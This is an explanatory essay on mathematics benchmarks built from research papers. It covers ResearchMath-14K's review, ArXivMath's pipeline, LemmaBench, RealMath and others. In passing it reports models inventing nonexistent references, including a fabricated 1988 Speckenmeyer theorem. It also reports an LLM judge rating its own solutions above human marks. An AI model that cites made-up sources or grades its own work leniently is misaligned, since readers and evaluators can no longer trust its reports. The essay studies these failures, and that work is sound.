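# Can automatically built benchmarks measure research-level ability in mathematics?

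## What a mathematics benchmark measures and how its items can be wrong

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking attempts at them. Testers give the problems to a language model (an AI system, such as GPT or Claude, that produces text in reply to text), mark its answers, and report the percentage it got right as its score. Each item in the benchmark consists of one problem and whatever a marker needs to grade an attempt at it. Often this is a reference answer, which the marker compares with the model's answer.

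In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, one of their examples, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. For a research benchmark, the phenomenon is the ability to settle questions that mathematicians had not settled.

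### From competitions to research

Competition problems used to be the usual stand-in for research-level problems. They are hard, short and carefully worded, they have known answers, and organisers write new ones every year. But they are now mostly too easy for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a public platform for testing models on mathematics, where GPT-5.5 scored 97% on two American high-school contests and 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. A year earlier, the best model had scored just under 5% on that Olympiad. MathArena has retired its competition tests.

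*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest score anyone has observed. By this measure, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks show high or very high saturation.

Harder tests have not stayed difficult for long either. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in December 2024 in response to an AI silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models solved 2% of it. On its hardest tier, scores were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025, but Claude Fable had reached 90% by the summer of 2026. Test makers therefore need new research-level items faster than experts can comfortably write them, and software that extracts problems from papers is an obvious source.

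Research problems, unlike competition problems, have no reference answer to grade against. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) observe in *OpenFrontiers* that this is what makes them research problems. A test maker can use a question that a recent paper has answered, or find a way of grading that needs no stored answer.

### Four ways to grade an attempt

Comparing final answers is the marking method that takes the fewest resources. The answer to each item is a number or a formula, and either a program or an LLM judge (a language model that marks answers or rates items) decides whether the model's answer equals the reference answer. This comparison is no longer the main source of error. When Dekoninck and colleagues replaced their algebra software with an LLM judge in August 2026 and re-marked older responses, the judge gave the correct mark 99.65% of the time.

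But a match shows only that the response ended in the stored value. That value may be wrong, and the model may have had no good reason for its answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' final answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their written reasoning, and adds that the gap shrinks for the best and largest models. A model can also guess the stored value. The organisers of a workshop described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) asked mathematicians for questions whose answers a reader could not realistically guess in several tries, but several of the questions turned out to have only a few possible answers.

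A program can instead check an object that the model constructs. This suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, a property called the generator-verifier gap. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) relies on this gap for HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems. One task in *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) is to build a network with as many points as possible, where no point has more than four neighbours and a path of at most five links joins any two points. The program checks both conditions and counts the points, so it can score a network even though the largest possible size is unknown. GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, submitted a valid network of 203 points, while the published record is 364.

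The check certifies that a submitted object has the required properties, but it cannot rule out a better one. It also doesn't work for most research questions, which ask for a proof of a general statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) adds that some checks only provide evidence, such as HorizonMath's, which accepts a conjectured formula when its value agrees with a high-precision numerical one. If no object of the required kind exists, no submission can pass. The makers of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of this type, estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable.

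Formal proof avoids most of these problems. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a small program, the kernel, can check step by step. A Lean item states a theorem and leaves a gap for the model to fill with a proof. A careful benchmark also checks that the submission proves the identical statement and adds no assumptions, since a model free to redefine a term could make the theorem trivial. If the submission passes these checks, the formal statement is true, and no referee has to read the proof. A false conjecture still makes a usable item, because the model can prove its negation.

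Lean's kernel cannot check that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A statement that doesn't is called a misformalisation, and there are enough of them that *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of research problems in Lean, classifies them by type. A model's failure to prove a statement is also hard to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, sometimes because Lean's mathematical library lacks standard results the argument depends on.

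The remaining method is for experts to read a written proof, which is how mathematicians judge one another's work. Referees can assess whether an argument is right, whether it is new and whether its citations are accurate, and they can ask for repairs instead of failing a proof over a slip. They can also miss errors, and *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one wrong intermediate claim can ruin a proof whose later steps all look fine. The main drawback is that reading is slow, and each new model produces more proofs to read. *Calabi-Yau at 50* gives this slowness as the reason the First Proof project, which relies on human graders, issues problems in batches of ten.

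LLMs can grade solutions in place of people, but some do it poorly. Dekoninck and colleagues compared three LLM judges on the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own solutions 85.7%, compared with 74.4% from human review, and gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 66.1%, compared with 47.0%. GPT-5.4's scores were within a point of the human scores for all three models it graded.

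### Who makes the items

Automatic extraction uses language models to find problems in documents and rewrite them as benchmark items, while mathematicians write or choose the items in a hand-curated set one by one. Many sets combine automated and human work. For MathArena's research questions, a language model first reads new papers, and a person later accepts, corrects or discards each candidate question.

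Forty-nine mathematicians contributed 100 questions to the Leipzig set, but much of the process was still automated. Language models screened each submission against the guidelines, and five models then attempted it. A question could go forward only if at most three of them answered correctly. After the workshop, a language-model review flagged 16 possible mathematical errors. Stump and colleagues report that contributors then revised 12 statements, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers dropped three questions. Further comparison with the models' solutions led contributors to correct four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

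"Hand-curated" refers to who wrote an item, not how many people checked it. Expert authorship does not guarantee correctness. An AI-assisted audit (a later check of a benchmark's items for errors) led to changes in 42% of FrontierMath's expert-written problems. Bean and colleagues advise test makers to verify all items, especially in large or automatically generated sets, where verification takes the most work. Hand curation may make a benchmark last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found expert-curated sets more resistant to saturation, but the groups they compared also differ in age, and older benchmarks saturate more.

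### How an item goes wrong

A research item can fail in at least six ways. The examples here are invented.

- The statement lacks a hypothesis. A paper fixes on its second page that all its integers are positive, and the extracted item asks only, "How many ordered pairs of integers (x, y) satisfy xy = 12?" The reference answer, 6, is right for the paper. For the question as written the answer is 12, since −3 times −4 counts as well. Such an item is not self-contained: a specialist cannot understand it as intended without the paper.
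- The reference answer is wrong. The item asks for the number of ways to colour the corners of a square black or white, treating colourings as the same when a rotation turns one into the other. There are 6. The software stored 16, the count before anyone allows for rotations, which stood one sentence earlier in the paper.
- The formal statement says something else. Erdős and Straus conjectured that for every integer n from 2 upwards, 4/n equals 1/x + 1/y + 1/z for some positive integers x, y and z. Someone writes this in Lean using natural numbers throughout. Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, so for every n above 4 the left side is 0, and so is the right side when x, y and z are all 2. A few lines of arithmetic "prove" the conjecture.
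- Somebody had already solved the problem. A survey from 2015 closes with a question, a 2018 paper answers it in the vocabulary of another field, and in 2026 the software copies the question out of the survey and labels it open.
- Somebody solves the problem later. The label was right in March. In July a proof appears online, and a model that finishes training in September has read it.
- The problem is open only because nobody tried. A contributor to a database remarks that n² + 1 never seems to be a multiple of 7. No proof is in print, since nobody has bothered to look for one. Checking the seven possible remainders settles it.

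An open problem is a question with no known solution, but a list may call a solved problem open because its keeper has not seen the solution. A benchmark stores a status label for each problem (open, partly solved or solved), which is true only as of a certain date. Yao and colleagues keep the date with each label and use "unassessed" for uncertain cases, including problems from lists that assert no current status.

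An out-of-date label raises the risk of contamination, which means that an item's solution is in the model's training data or in material the model can reach during the test. A closed-book test, which gives the model no access to the web or the literature, prevents only the second kind. Contamination also comes in degrees. Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, describe a spectrum with reproducing a published solution at one end and recombining known techniques, which can be legitimate research, towards the other. They concede that it can be hard to judge where a given proof falls.

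A benchmark item that poses a neglected problem may contain no errors, and a correct proof of it is new, but the proof is not in itself evidence that the problem was hard. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems of Paul Erdős, has criticised the use of that list as a benchmark partly for this reason. Many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Others, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous and had been the subject of numerous papers.

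### What a score can support

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Shepard (2016) describes a century of disagreement over the term in educational testing and quotes the definition that the American professional standards settled on, which ties the interpretation of a score to a proposed use. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

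People use mathematics scores to rank models, to track progress over time, and to claim that a model has reached some level of ability. Of these uses, ranking depends least on the quality of the items. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, recalls that when researchers built a fresh test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the order of the models hardly changed. Wrong labels also seem to affect scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 models on a difficult image benchmark before and after adding corrected answers. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, and about half of its original errors were on images for which no accepted answer was correct. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.90 on a sample of the benchmark, where 1 means identical. For mathematics, Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS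 Open*, argues that misformalised conjectures are probably easier than the real ones but unlikely to favour one model strongly over another.

That last point is a plausible guess that has not been measured, and what holds for images may not carry over to theorems. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives a reason to be less confident with language models: testers do not know what each model trained on, so a worse model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Rankings also become less reliable near the top of the scale, because once several models have solved nearly every sound item, most of the remaining difference between them comes from the broken ones.

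Scores can track progress only if the test and its conditions stay the same, which they rarely do. In Leipzig the best single-run result rose from 44 questions in May 2026 to 91 in September, but the September models had web search and code execution, and the May models had neither. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the September models, solved 90 questions with a code interpreter but only 68 without one, because it used up its budget on repeated web searches. Better models surely account for much of the rise since May, but the two results cannot show how much. Leaked solutions and unannounced corrections to the items also make trends harder to interpret.

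A claim about a model's level of ability depends on correct items, correct grading, and problems that resemble actual research. A wrong reference answer changes the measured level even if it leaves the ranking of models unchanged. The choice of what to test also affects the measured level. Dekoninck and colleagues call all benchmarks proxies for research capability, and list making conjectures and conveying ideas among what their own platform leaves out. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that open problems are a closer measure, because solving one directly shows whether AI can advance a field. This is true only of problems that someone wanted solved and had seriously attempted. The label "open" doesn't show whether a problem meets those conditions. To find problems that do, Bloom went through 652 open Erdős problems and chose 68 by personal judgement.

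## ResearchMath-14K and its 138 expert reviews

*ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents 14,056 research problems as training data for language models, not as a benchmark. Son and colleagues have no solutions to most of the problems, so attempts at those can't be marked against one. The collection is still the clearest case of research problems gathered by software on a large scale. The paper includes the prompts given to the models, describes the design of each check, and lists what the checks left out. Anyone building a benchmark of this size would have to take much the same steps.

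Son and colleagues compare their dataset with research-level sets of 25 to 2,500 problems, all meant for testing. They believe theirs is the largest available for training. Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench* lists slightly more open problems (14,865), each with a link to its source, but the company built it in a two-day sprint and its announcement describes no checks.

### From 1,233 documents to 14,056 problems

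Son and colleagues looked in three places for questions that mathematicians had published but could not answer. They searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts that mention open or unsolved problems, and found 524 papers. A Google search gave 161 web pages, some of them on Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site MathOverflow. The other 548 documents were either curated lists or problem sheets from workshops and conferences.

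An AI agent (a language model that can open files, search the web and carry out a task in several steps) then read the documents one at a time. This extractor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, discarded documents behind a paywall and skipped papers that mention open problems without posing any. It copied each open question in the remaining documents word for word, noted the page, and drafted a version meant to make sense without the document. Its instructions were to add no facts the document did not support, and to set a question aside if it could not recover a definition the question needed. It found 20,835 questions, with a median of 10 per document and a maximum of 358.

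Son and colleagues found that some of the extracted questions still lacked definitions, notation or hypotheses assumed in the original paper. So they passed the questions to a second agent, the refiner, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The refiner reread the paper and added the missing material to the statement. It also searched up to ten later papers that cite or extend the source, both for background and to check whether anyone had solved the problem. The average statement grew from 290 characters to 1,192.

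The refiner's additions could make up most of a problem. One extraction contained only the assumption that the distance between two curves tends to 0 as time runs backwards. The refiner specified the kind of space the curves lie in, stated that both are geodesics (the straightest paths in that space), and added the question of whether the distance tends to infinity as time runs forwards. This is a good item only if the refiner reconstructed the paper's question correctly.

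The same problem often appears on several lists. To remove repeats, Son and colleagues turned every statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and compared all pairs. If two problems had a similarity above 0.9, in either the extracted or the refined wording, they kept only one. This removed 6,779 problems, almost a third, and left 14,056.

They set the threshold high because questions from one paper share a lot of background text. Two problems with a similarity just under 0.9 concerned the same property of convex bodies, but one required a body that lacks the property and the other a body that has it. Some pairs just above 0.9 are presumably distinct too, in which case the filter removed good problems. For a benchmark that would be a minor loss, since a discarded problem cannot distort a score.

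The remaining problems vary widely in ambition. One is to prove the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Another is to prove that a particular curve has no rational points, which mathematicians can already do if they assume that conjecture. Son and colleagues regard narrow questions like the second as closer to a mathematician's daily work, and wanted the set to include them. The remaining problems also include 311 in a cross-disciplinary category, with questions about the origin of language and about which stars become supernovae.

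### What the status labels rest on

Son and colleagues label 8,313 of the problems open (59.1%), 2,489 unknown (17.7%), 2,083 partly solved (14.8%) and 1,171 solved (8.3%). The "unknown" label seems to cover the kind of doubtful case that Yao and colleagues call "unassessed".

These labels are the least well documented part of the pipeline. The extractor is instructed to mark a question as solved only if the source document does, so a list from 1995 would yield statuses as of 1995. Updating them depends on the refiner's search of later papers. But the refiner prompt that Son and colleagues print does not mention later papers, and its output format has no field for status. Under that prompt, the refiner's only task is to rewrite a draft question completely and faithfully. The search may well have run under other instructions, but an outsider cannot tell how the agent picked its ten papers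 or what evidence was enough to call a problem open.

Ten papers might be enough for a question that few people have read, but a well-known list of problems can have hundreds of citations, and someone who solves a problem from it may never cite the list. Son and colleagues report no check that measures how often the labels are right.

### The checks by language models

To test the refiner, Son and colleagues drew 500 records at random and asked GPT-5.5 whether the extracted and refined versions of each question were self-contained. It passed 67.2% of the extracted questions and 94.2% of the refined ones. The refiner fixed 142 questions but introduced problems in 7 that had passed.

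This is good evidence that refining helps, because the sample was random and the improvement is far too large to be chance. The 94.2% figure itself is less reliable, because the judge was the same model that had extracted the questions. Even if it is accurate, about 800 of the 14,056 statements would still have gaps. One statement that failed depends on a sequence "produced by the standard recursive process", but the refined text doesn't give the process.

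A missing definition is also easier for such a judge to detect than a wrong one. If the refiner fills a gap with a plausible but wrong definition, the statement becomes self-contained and passes.

Son and colleagues compared the difficulty of ResearchMath-14K with that of four other sets. Two of these, AceMath and NuminaMath, are large training sets at olympiad level or below. The others are the American high-school contest AIME and HLE-Verified, a corrected version of the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam. They sampled 90 problems from each of the five sets and formed 1,000 pairs, each with problems from two different sets. They used GPT-5-mini to judge which problem in each pair needed more steps, which needed more prior knowledge, and which was less like familiar problems. They then converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and ResearchMath-14K led by roughly 400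 points on all three criteria. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91% against the opponent.

GPT-5-mini was instructed not to solve the problems fully, so its ratings measure how hard a problem looks. A long statement full of specialist terms looks hard even if the problem has a three-line answer. Nobody can check the ratings against actual difficulty either, because the difficulty of an unsolved problem is unknown.

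Son and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They gave two models 86 problems from each set, matched for length of statement, and measured how much text the models produced. Both wrote about 17 times as much on ResearchMath-14K as on NuminaMath. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about a third less on ResearchMath-14K than on HLE-Verified, while GLM-5.2 wrote about a fifth more, so the amount of text does not reflect ResearchMath-14K's large lead over HLE-Verified in the ratings. Length is an ambiguous measure, since a model may also write more because a problem is badly posed.

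### What the four PhD students found

Four PhD students in mathematics, none of whom had helped to build the set, reviewed problems for $26 a review. Each received a pool of about 1,000 problems from their own field and picked those they felt familiar enough to judge. They rated each statement on five criteria: notation, terminology, assumptions, clarity of the goal, and whether it avoided references to things the reader cannot see. They were to imagine a specialist who can consult the standard literature but not the source paper. The scale ran from 1 to 5, but the reviewers used only 1, 3 and 5.

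After Son and colleagues removed three superseded submissions, 138 reviews remained, about one for every hundred problems. In 115 of them (83.3%), the problem statement got top marks on all five points. Only four reviews included the lowest mark on any point. Clarity of the goal was rated lowest overall, though it still got a 5 in 92.8% of the reviews.

Nineteen reviews include notes about errors or possible improvements. Son and colleagues class five of these as reports of specific defects that could mislead or block a reader. According to the reviewers, one statement described a complex Lie group as a compact real one, and another gave a characterisation without saying that it holds only for affine varieties. The reviewers also reported two conditions wrongly presented as equivalent and an instruction cut from "prove or disprove" to "or disprove".

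The remaining defect is in a question about negatively curved manifolds, spaces that bend like a saddle at every point. The question includes a pinching condition, which keeps the curvature between two bounds. The reviewer changed the condition from strict (<), which excludes the bounds, to weak (≤), which includes them, and explained that the choice affects whether the question has already been resolved. The statement is clear either way, so a check for self-containedness would normally let it through. The review form had no question about whether a problem was still open, and the reviewer caught the defect only by knowing what was already settled.

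Son and colleagues describe the other 14 notes as mainly suggestions about notation, presentation and clarity. That is a fair description for training data, but some of these notes would matter more in a benchmark. In one, a reviewer asked for the characteristic of a field, a basic property on which the truth of many algebraic statements depends. In another, a reviewer proposed a condition on the dimension to direct the problem at a nontrivial case. Without such a condition, a model might settle only the trivial case, and that could reasonably count as answering the question. Five therefore undercounts the items that could cause problems in a test. Son and colleagues warn against reading the frequency of notes as an error rate, and they left the flagged statements uncorrected in the released set.

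### What the review left out

The review was deliberately limited to whether a specialist could understand a problem from its statement and begin working on it. Reviewers were not asked to check whether the problem was still open, whether the statement matched the source, whether the problem could be solved, or whether it was as hard as research usually is. One reviewer called a problem "suitable as evaluation data", but none of the five ratings measured suitability for evaluation.

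For a benchmark of open problems, these omissions matter more than anything the review covered. A problem solved in 2009 can get top marks on all five points, and so can a clearly stated question that the refiner made up.

The sample has weaknesses too, most of which Son and colleagues point out. Reviewers who choose their own items tend to choose familiar, tractable or interesting ones, and the worst statements may be those nobody felt able to judge. One reviewer, a specialist in number theory and arithmetic geometry, wrote 99 of the 138 reviews, while the other three wrote 21, 13 and 5. Number theory makes up only 5.7% of the set. Mathematical physics and discrete mathematics together make up 27.9%, and no reviewer specialised in either. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points on either side of the 83.3%.

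It is also unclear how much two reviewers would agree. Only one problem identifier appears in reviews by two people, and both gave it top marks. But they described different problems, one about length spectra and the other about a bound on the injectivity radius. Son and colleagues could not establish which problem the identifier belonged to, and rightly did not count the matching marks as agreement.

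### Why this may be enough for training

Son and colleagues argue that the ratings support using the problems for training. A training problem has to be clear enough for a model to make a serious attempt at it, and most of the reviewed statements were. Whether the problem is still open hardly matters, because a model can learn just as much from attempting a solved one.

Their training results strengthen this argument. Two open-weight models wrote 220,000 attempts at the problems, with instructions to commit to a definite answer even if it might be wrong. In a sample of 1,000 attempts from the filtered training set, Claude Fable 5.1 judged the approach correct in only 4.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.7%. When Son and colleagues trained models from three families on the filtered attempts, scores on graduate- and research-level tests still rose by an average of 2.1 points. Training on two established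 datasets, whose solutions the same judges mostly accepted, changed those scores by 0.0 and −0.5 points. Son and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so a two-point difference is suggestive at best. But if models can learn from attempts that are mostly wrong, badly stated problems should do little harm when they make up only a few per cent of the set.

The argument does not carry over to testing, because a bad test item produces a wrong or meaningless mark, while a bad training problem is only one weak example among thousands. There is also still no dependable way to mark the answers. Of the 994 attempts that both judges assessed, they both called the approach correct in 25, only about half of those that at least one judge accepted. A model's score would depend heavily on which judge did the marking.

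To study existing models, Son and colleagues gave 90 problems from the set to each of eight open-weight models, without web access, and checked whether the sources that the models cited exist. Of the 720 responses, 54.0% contained at least one reference that the checking agent judged to be fake. This is a sound use of unsolved problems, because checking whether a paper exists requires neither a proof nor a reference answer, but it doesn't measure whether a model can solve the problems.

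### OpenConjecture and Bolzano

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenConjecture, a collection that avoids some of these difficulties by taking less from each paper. Its software extracts only passages that authors present as conjectures, and only from recent arXiv papers, so there has been little time to solve them. The first release, in March 2026, held 890 conjectures. By June, a small model, GPT-5 Mini, had labelled 3,030 as open.

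For their own experiment, Jenne and colleagues dropped conjectures from papers outside mathematics proper and had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, recheck those labels for the remaining 2,261. It rejected 337, or 15%. Experts checked neither set of labels, so the true error rate could be higher or lower, but a disagreement this large suggests that one pass by a small model is not enough.

They then gave 200 randomly sampled conjectures to a series of GPT models, which proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Some of the counterexamples were suspiciously simple, such as a graph with a single vertex or the trivial group, which has only one element. Jenne and colleagues suspect that in at least some of these cases the mathematicians who posed the conjecture meant to exclude the example but didn't say so. If so, the mistake was in the original wording, and software that copied the conjecture accurately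 would have copied the mistake too. Jenne and colleagues do not use the collection to compare models. Anyone who did would have to decide whether such counterexamples count as solutions.

*Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) aimed instead to solve problems. In this system, several copies of a language model look for proofs in parallel and another copy criticises them. To find problems for it, other agents extracted about 3,800 from papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. In the later, more structured version of this process, the agents also checked whether the paper itself answered the question, searched the literature for a solution, and excluded any problem they found to be solved.

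The results still included rediscoveries of known results and proofs that relied on missing assumptions or addressed weaker versions of the original question. Zámečník and colleagues warn that a correct proof of a badly extracted statement may not advance the original problem, so they went back to the source paper after the system produced a promising proof. In the final audit of selected results, a model had to find support for the claimed problem in the source and treat the extracted wording only as a hint.

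This way of handling extraction errors saves work, because Bolzano's screening picked out 485 promising results and nobody had to compare the other 3,300 or so statements with their sources. It suits a search for new theorems, where a garbled problem that produces nothing wastes only computing time. In a benchmark, the same problem would count as a failure by the model.

Zámečník and colleagues report 214 solved problems, but 210 of these are estimates that rest partly on assessments by language models. The other four come from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The papers' authors confirmed these four solutions, in two cases after reviewing only the main idea. Zámečník and colleagues add that their screening can miss good results, so some of the other problems may also have been solved. Dividing 214 by 3,800 gives 5.6%, but that is not a success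 rate, since neither the number of solutions nor the number of sound problems is known.

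## ArXivMath and other questions extracted from new papers

Most problems in ResearchMath-14K have no reference answer because nobody has solved them, but a theorem in a new paper comes with one. If mathematicians prove that some constant equals 3/7, software can turn the result into a question about the constant's value, with 3/7 as the reference answer. The question was a research problem a few weeks earlier, and the solution cannot have been in the training data of a model that was finished before the paper appeared. Thousands of mathematics papers come out every month, so test makers can replace old questions with new ones whenever they are concerned about contamination.

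### RealMath

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, May 2025) is an early benchmark of this kind. It draws its questions from the typesetting code of arXiv papers. OpenAI's o3-mini picks out theorems that determine a single exact answer, rewrites each as a question and answer, and discards pairs whose answer is easy to guess or visible in the surrounding text. In a run on 3,922 papers from 2022, the software found 14,747 theorems. Only 407 had a single exact answer, and 280 question-answer pairs remained after filtering.

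More than 97% of the theorems were excluded because of their form. These included inequalities, because a model could answer with a weaker bound that is also true, and existence theorems that construct nothing. Zhang and colleagues accept this limitation. They point out that in a paper proving P ≠ NP, the only interesting part would be the proof, which no question of this type could test.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a theorem about permutations, but the question they print is missing a hypothesis. The theorem counts permutations of length n that are "shallow" (a technical condition on how far the entries have moved), have no three entries increasing from left to right, and look the same after a half-turn of their diagram. For even n there are n²/4 + 1 of them. The printed question leaves out the word "shallow". For n = 4 the formula gives 5, but six permutations fit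 the printed question: 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321. The extra one is 3412, which is not shallow. Models also receive the text before the theorem, which might let them infer the missing condition, and Zhang and colleagues may simply have shortened the question for their introduction.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 633 questions by hand and rejected about 6%, although the set they tested models on also has 633. They assume the theorems themselves are correct and expect any noise from false ones to be small. They also count ambiguous wording as a benefit, because mathematics in practice is ambiguous too. This is a weak argument for a test, since a model can't ask what a question means, as a mathematician could, and has to guess which reading the stored answer is for.

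The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 49.1% of the questions correctly. Its score ranged from 97.5% on questions that weaker models found easy to 27.9% on the hard ones. Five of the nine months of papers were from 2022, well before o3 finished training, so contamination could have raised these scores.

### LemmaBench and the price of asking for proofs

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) asks for proofs rather than single final answers. Its items are lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. A language model reads everything in the paper before the lemma and adds the definitions and assumptions it needs. A model then judges whether the resulting statement is self-contained. One week of papers yields hundreds of lemmas, while a month of papers yields tens of final-answer questions.

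The first edition used 376 lemmas from August 2025. GPT-5 approved 78.5% of the statements it had completed, and mathematicians confirmed that 90.0% of the approved statements were self-contained. Peyronnet and colleagues tried eight combinations of model and method, and the confirmed share ranged from 75.5% to 96.5%.

The top figure, 96.5%, is for lemmas that Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed and passed, and it conflicts with another result in the same paper. GPT-5 judged 254 such lemmas and accepted 183, all of which were sound on manual inspection. Only 17 of the 71 it rejected were sound, so the total is 200 out of 254, or 79%. Gemini was also very lenient when judging GPT-5's statements. It passed 293 of 296, although the mathematicians had found about a tenth of them incomplete. A cautious estimate is that 10–20% of the statements that get through are missing something.

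A self-contained lemma from a research paper may also be easy to prove. Peyronnet and colleagues include an example stating that if au ≤ b + c log u, with a and c positive and u at least 1, then u is at most the larger of e^(b/c) and 4c²/a². The proof takes two lines and is closer to homework than to research. If c log u ≤ b, the first bound follows. Otherwise, au < 2c log u, and the second bound follows because log u ≤ √u.

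Marking is harder, because an LLM judge has to decide whether each proof is correct. In the first edition, experts read 44 of the proofs that the judges had accepted and found 67% to 83% of them correct, depending on the model. They read none of the rejected proofs, so nobody knows how many of those were correct.

In the April 2026 edition, which has 120 lemmas, GPT-5.5 judged 40.8% of its own proofs correct. Gemini 3.1 accepted 65.8% of those proofs and 69.2% of its own, so the two judges rank the models differently. Peyronnet and colleagues report the stricter judge's figure and expect the judges to be at least as reliable as before, but they have no human marks for this edition. The published rise from about 12% to 41% in eight months probably reflects real progress, but its size depends on the judges, which changed along with the models.

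### ArXivMath since August 2026

MathArena's ArXivMath again uses questions with final answers. Dekoninck and colleagues release an edition every month, based on the previous month's papers. Until the summer of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions from abstracts alone. It produced roughly 200 candidates a month, of which about 30 passed automatic filters and human review. By that summer GPT-5.5 was answering 74% of the questions correctly, and in August the team rebuilt the process to find harder ones.

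The new process starts with a model that reads only titles and abstracts. It must accept any paper that reports a counterexample to a conjecture, a result that decides between competing conjectures, a negative answer to an open question, or a result that differs from an earlier prediction. Other papers pass only if the abstract shows that the answer itself was previously unknown and hard to determine.

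This preference follows from how ArXivMath marks answers. A model needs only the final value, so a result that is hard to prove can still make an easy question. If mathematicians had long conjectured that a constant is 2 and a new paper confirms it, a model can answer "2" from memory. If the paper refutes the conjecture, relying on memory gives the wrong answer. The hardest questions to answer by recall are therefore those that earlier papers stated as open and whose answers were unexpected.

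For each paper that passes, a model reads the complete source and writes at most one question. The model must define every unusual object and convention, avoid giving the answer away, and supply up to four passages that support the result. Dekoninck and colleagues tell it to return no question rather than a poor one.

A verifier, which is another model call, then receives the question and the supporting passages but not the stored answer, and has to derive the answer itself. It also runs nine checks, including whether the question is self-contained, whether a missing hypothesis could change the answer, and whether the result is new. A question that fails any check is rejected. Withholding the answer is a good way to catch misread formulas. But the passages usually contain the theorem, so the verifier mostly checks that the question matches the paper and cannot establish whether the paper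 is right. It also assesses novelty from those passages, so a question counts as previously open largely because the people who answered it described it that way.

The last step is human review by Dekoninck and colleagues, who are not specialists in each paper's subject. In a published analysis of a question about polyominoes (shapes made of unit squares), one of them admits to being "by no means an expert" in that area. Using the paper, they check that each question is well defined, non-trivial and interesting, and drop it if they have doubts. An edition costs about $100 and takes one day of human work. Recent editions have about 50 questions, so the reviewers have roughly ten minutes for each, which is enough to compare a question with a theorem but far too little to referee the proof.

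### One question from paper to item

The December 2025 edition contains a question about oriented graphs, which consist of points, called vertices, joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow between any two vertices. Following the arrows may lead back to the starting vertex, forming a loop. The task is to find the largest share of the vertices that might need to be deleted to remove every loop, if no vertex touches more than four arrows.

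The source paper, by Ai and colleagues, proves that deleting three-sevenths of the vertices is always enough, and a symmetric graph with seven vertices shows that no smaller share always works. The theorem is an inequality, a form that RealMath excluded. ArXivMath turns it into a question with a single answer: find the exact value of the smallest constant c such that deleting cn vertices is always enough in a graph with n vertices. The question also defines its terms, and the stored answer is 3/7.

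Models gave 3/7 in 10.4% of attempts and 2/5 in all the others. The wrong value, 2/5, comes from a graph with five vertices, each joined to the other four, where two deletions are enough. Gemini 3 Flash often attributed this value to a theorem that Speckenmeyer supposedly proved in 1988.

The successful attempts found the seven-vertex graph, which proves that the constant is at least 3/7. None gave a valid proof that it is no larger, and some cited papers that do not exist, but they still earned full marks. A mathematician would say they had proved only half the theorem, though finding the right example is a real part of research, and most attempts failed to find this one. Models are now even told in their instructions that a correct guess will earn full credit.

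### Corrections, and errors that stay in the paper

Dekoninck and colleagues recheck the questions after models have attempted them, because the answers sometimes expose an ambiguity that the reviewers missed. They rarely change a question at that point, since a rewritten question could favour models that had already seen it, and they remove one only if they confirm a serious fault.

Most of the mistakes they describe in detail concern how they ran the models, which can distort scores even when every question is correct. On Project Euler, a set of programming problems that MathArena also used, they at first limited models to 20 uses of a code tool. They raised the limit to 200 after a user complained, and DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. The phrase "think step by step" in their prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. Some of these faults affected the public leaderboard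 for a time.

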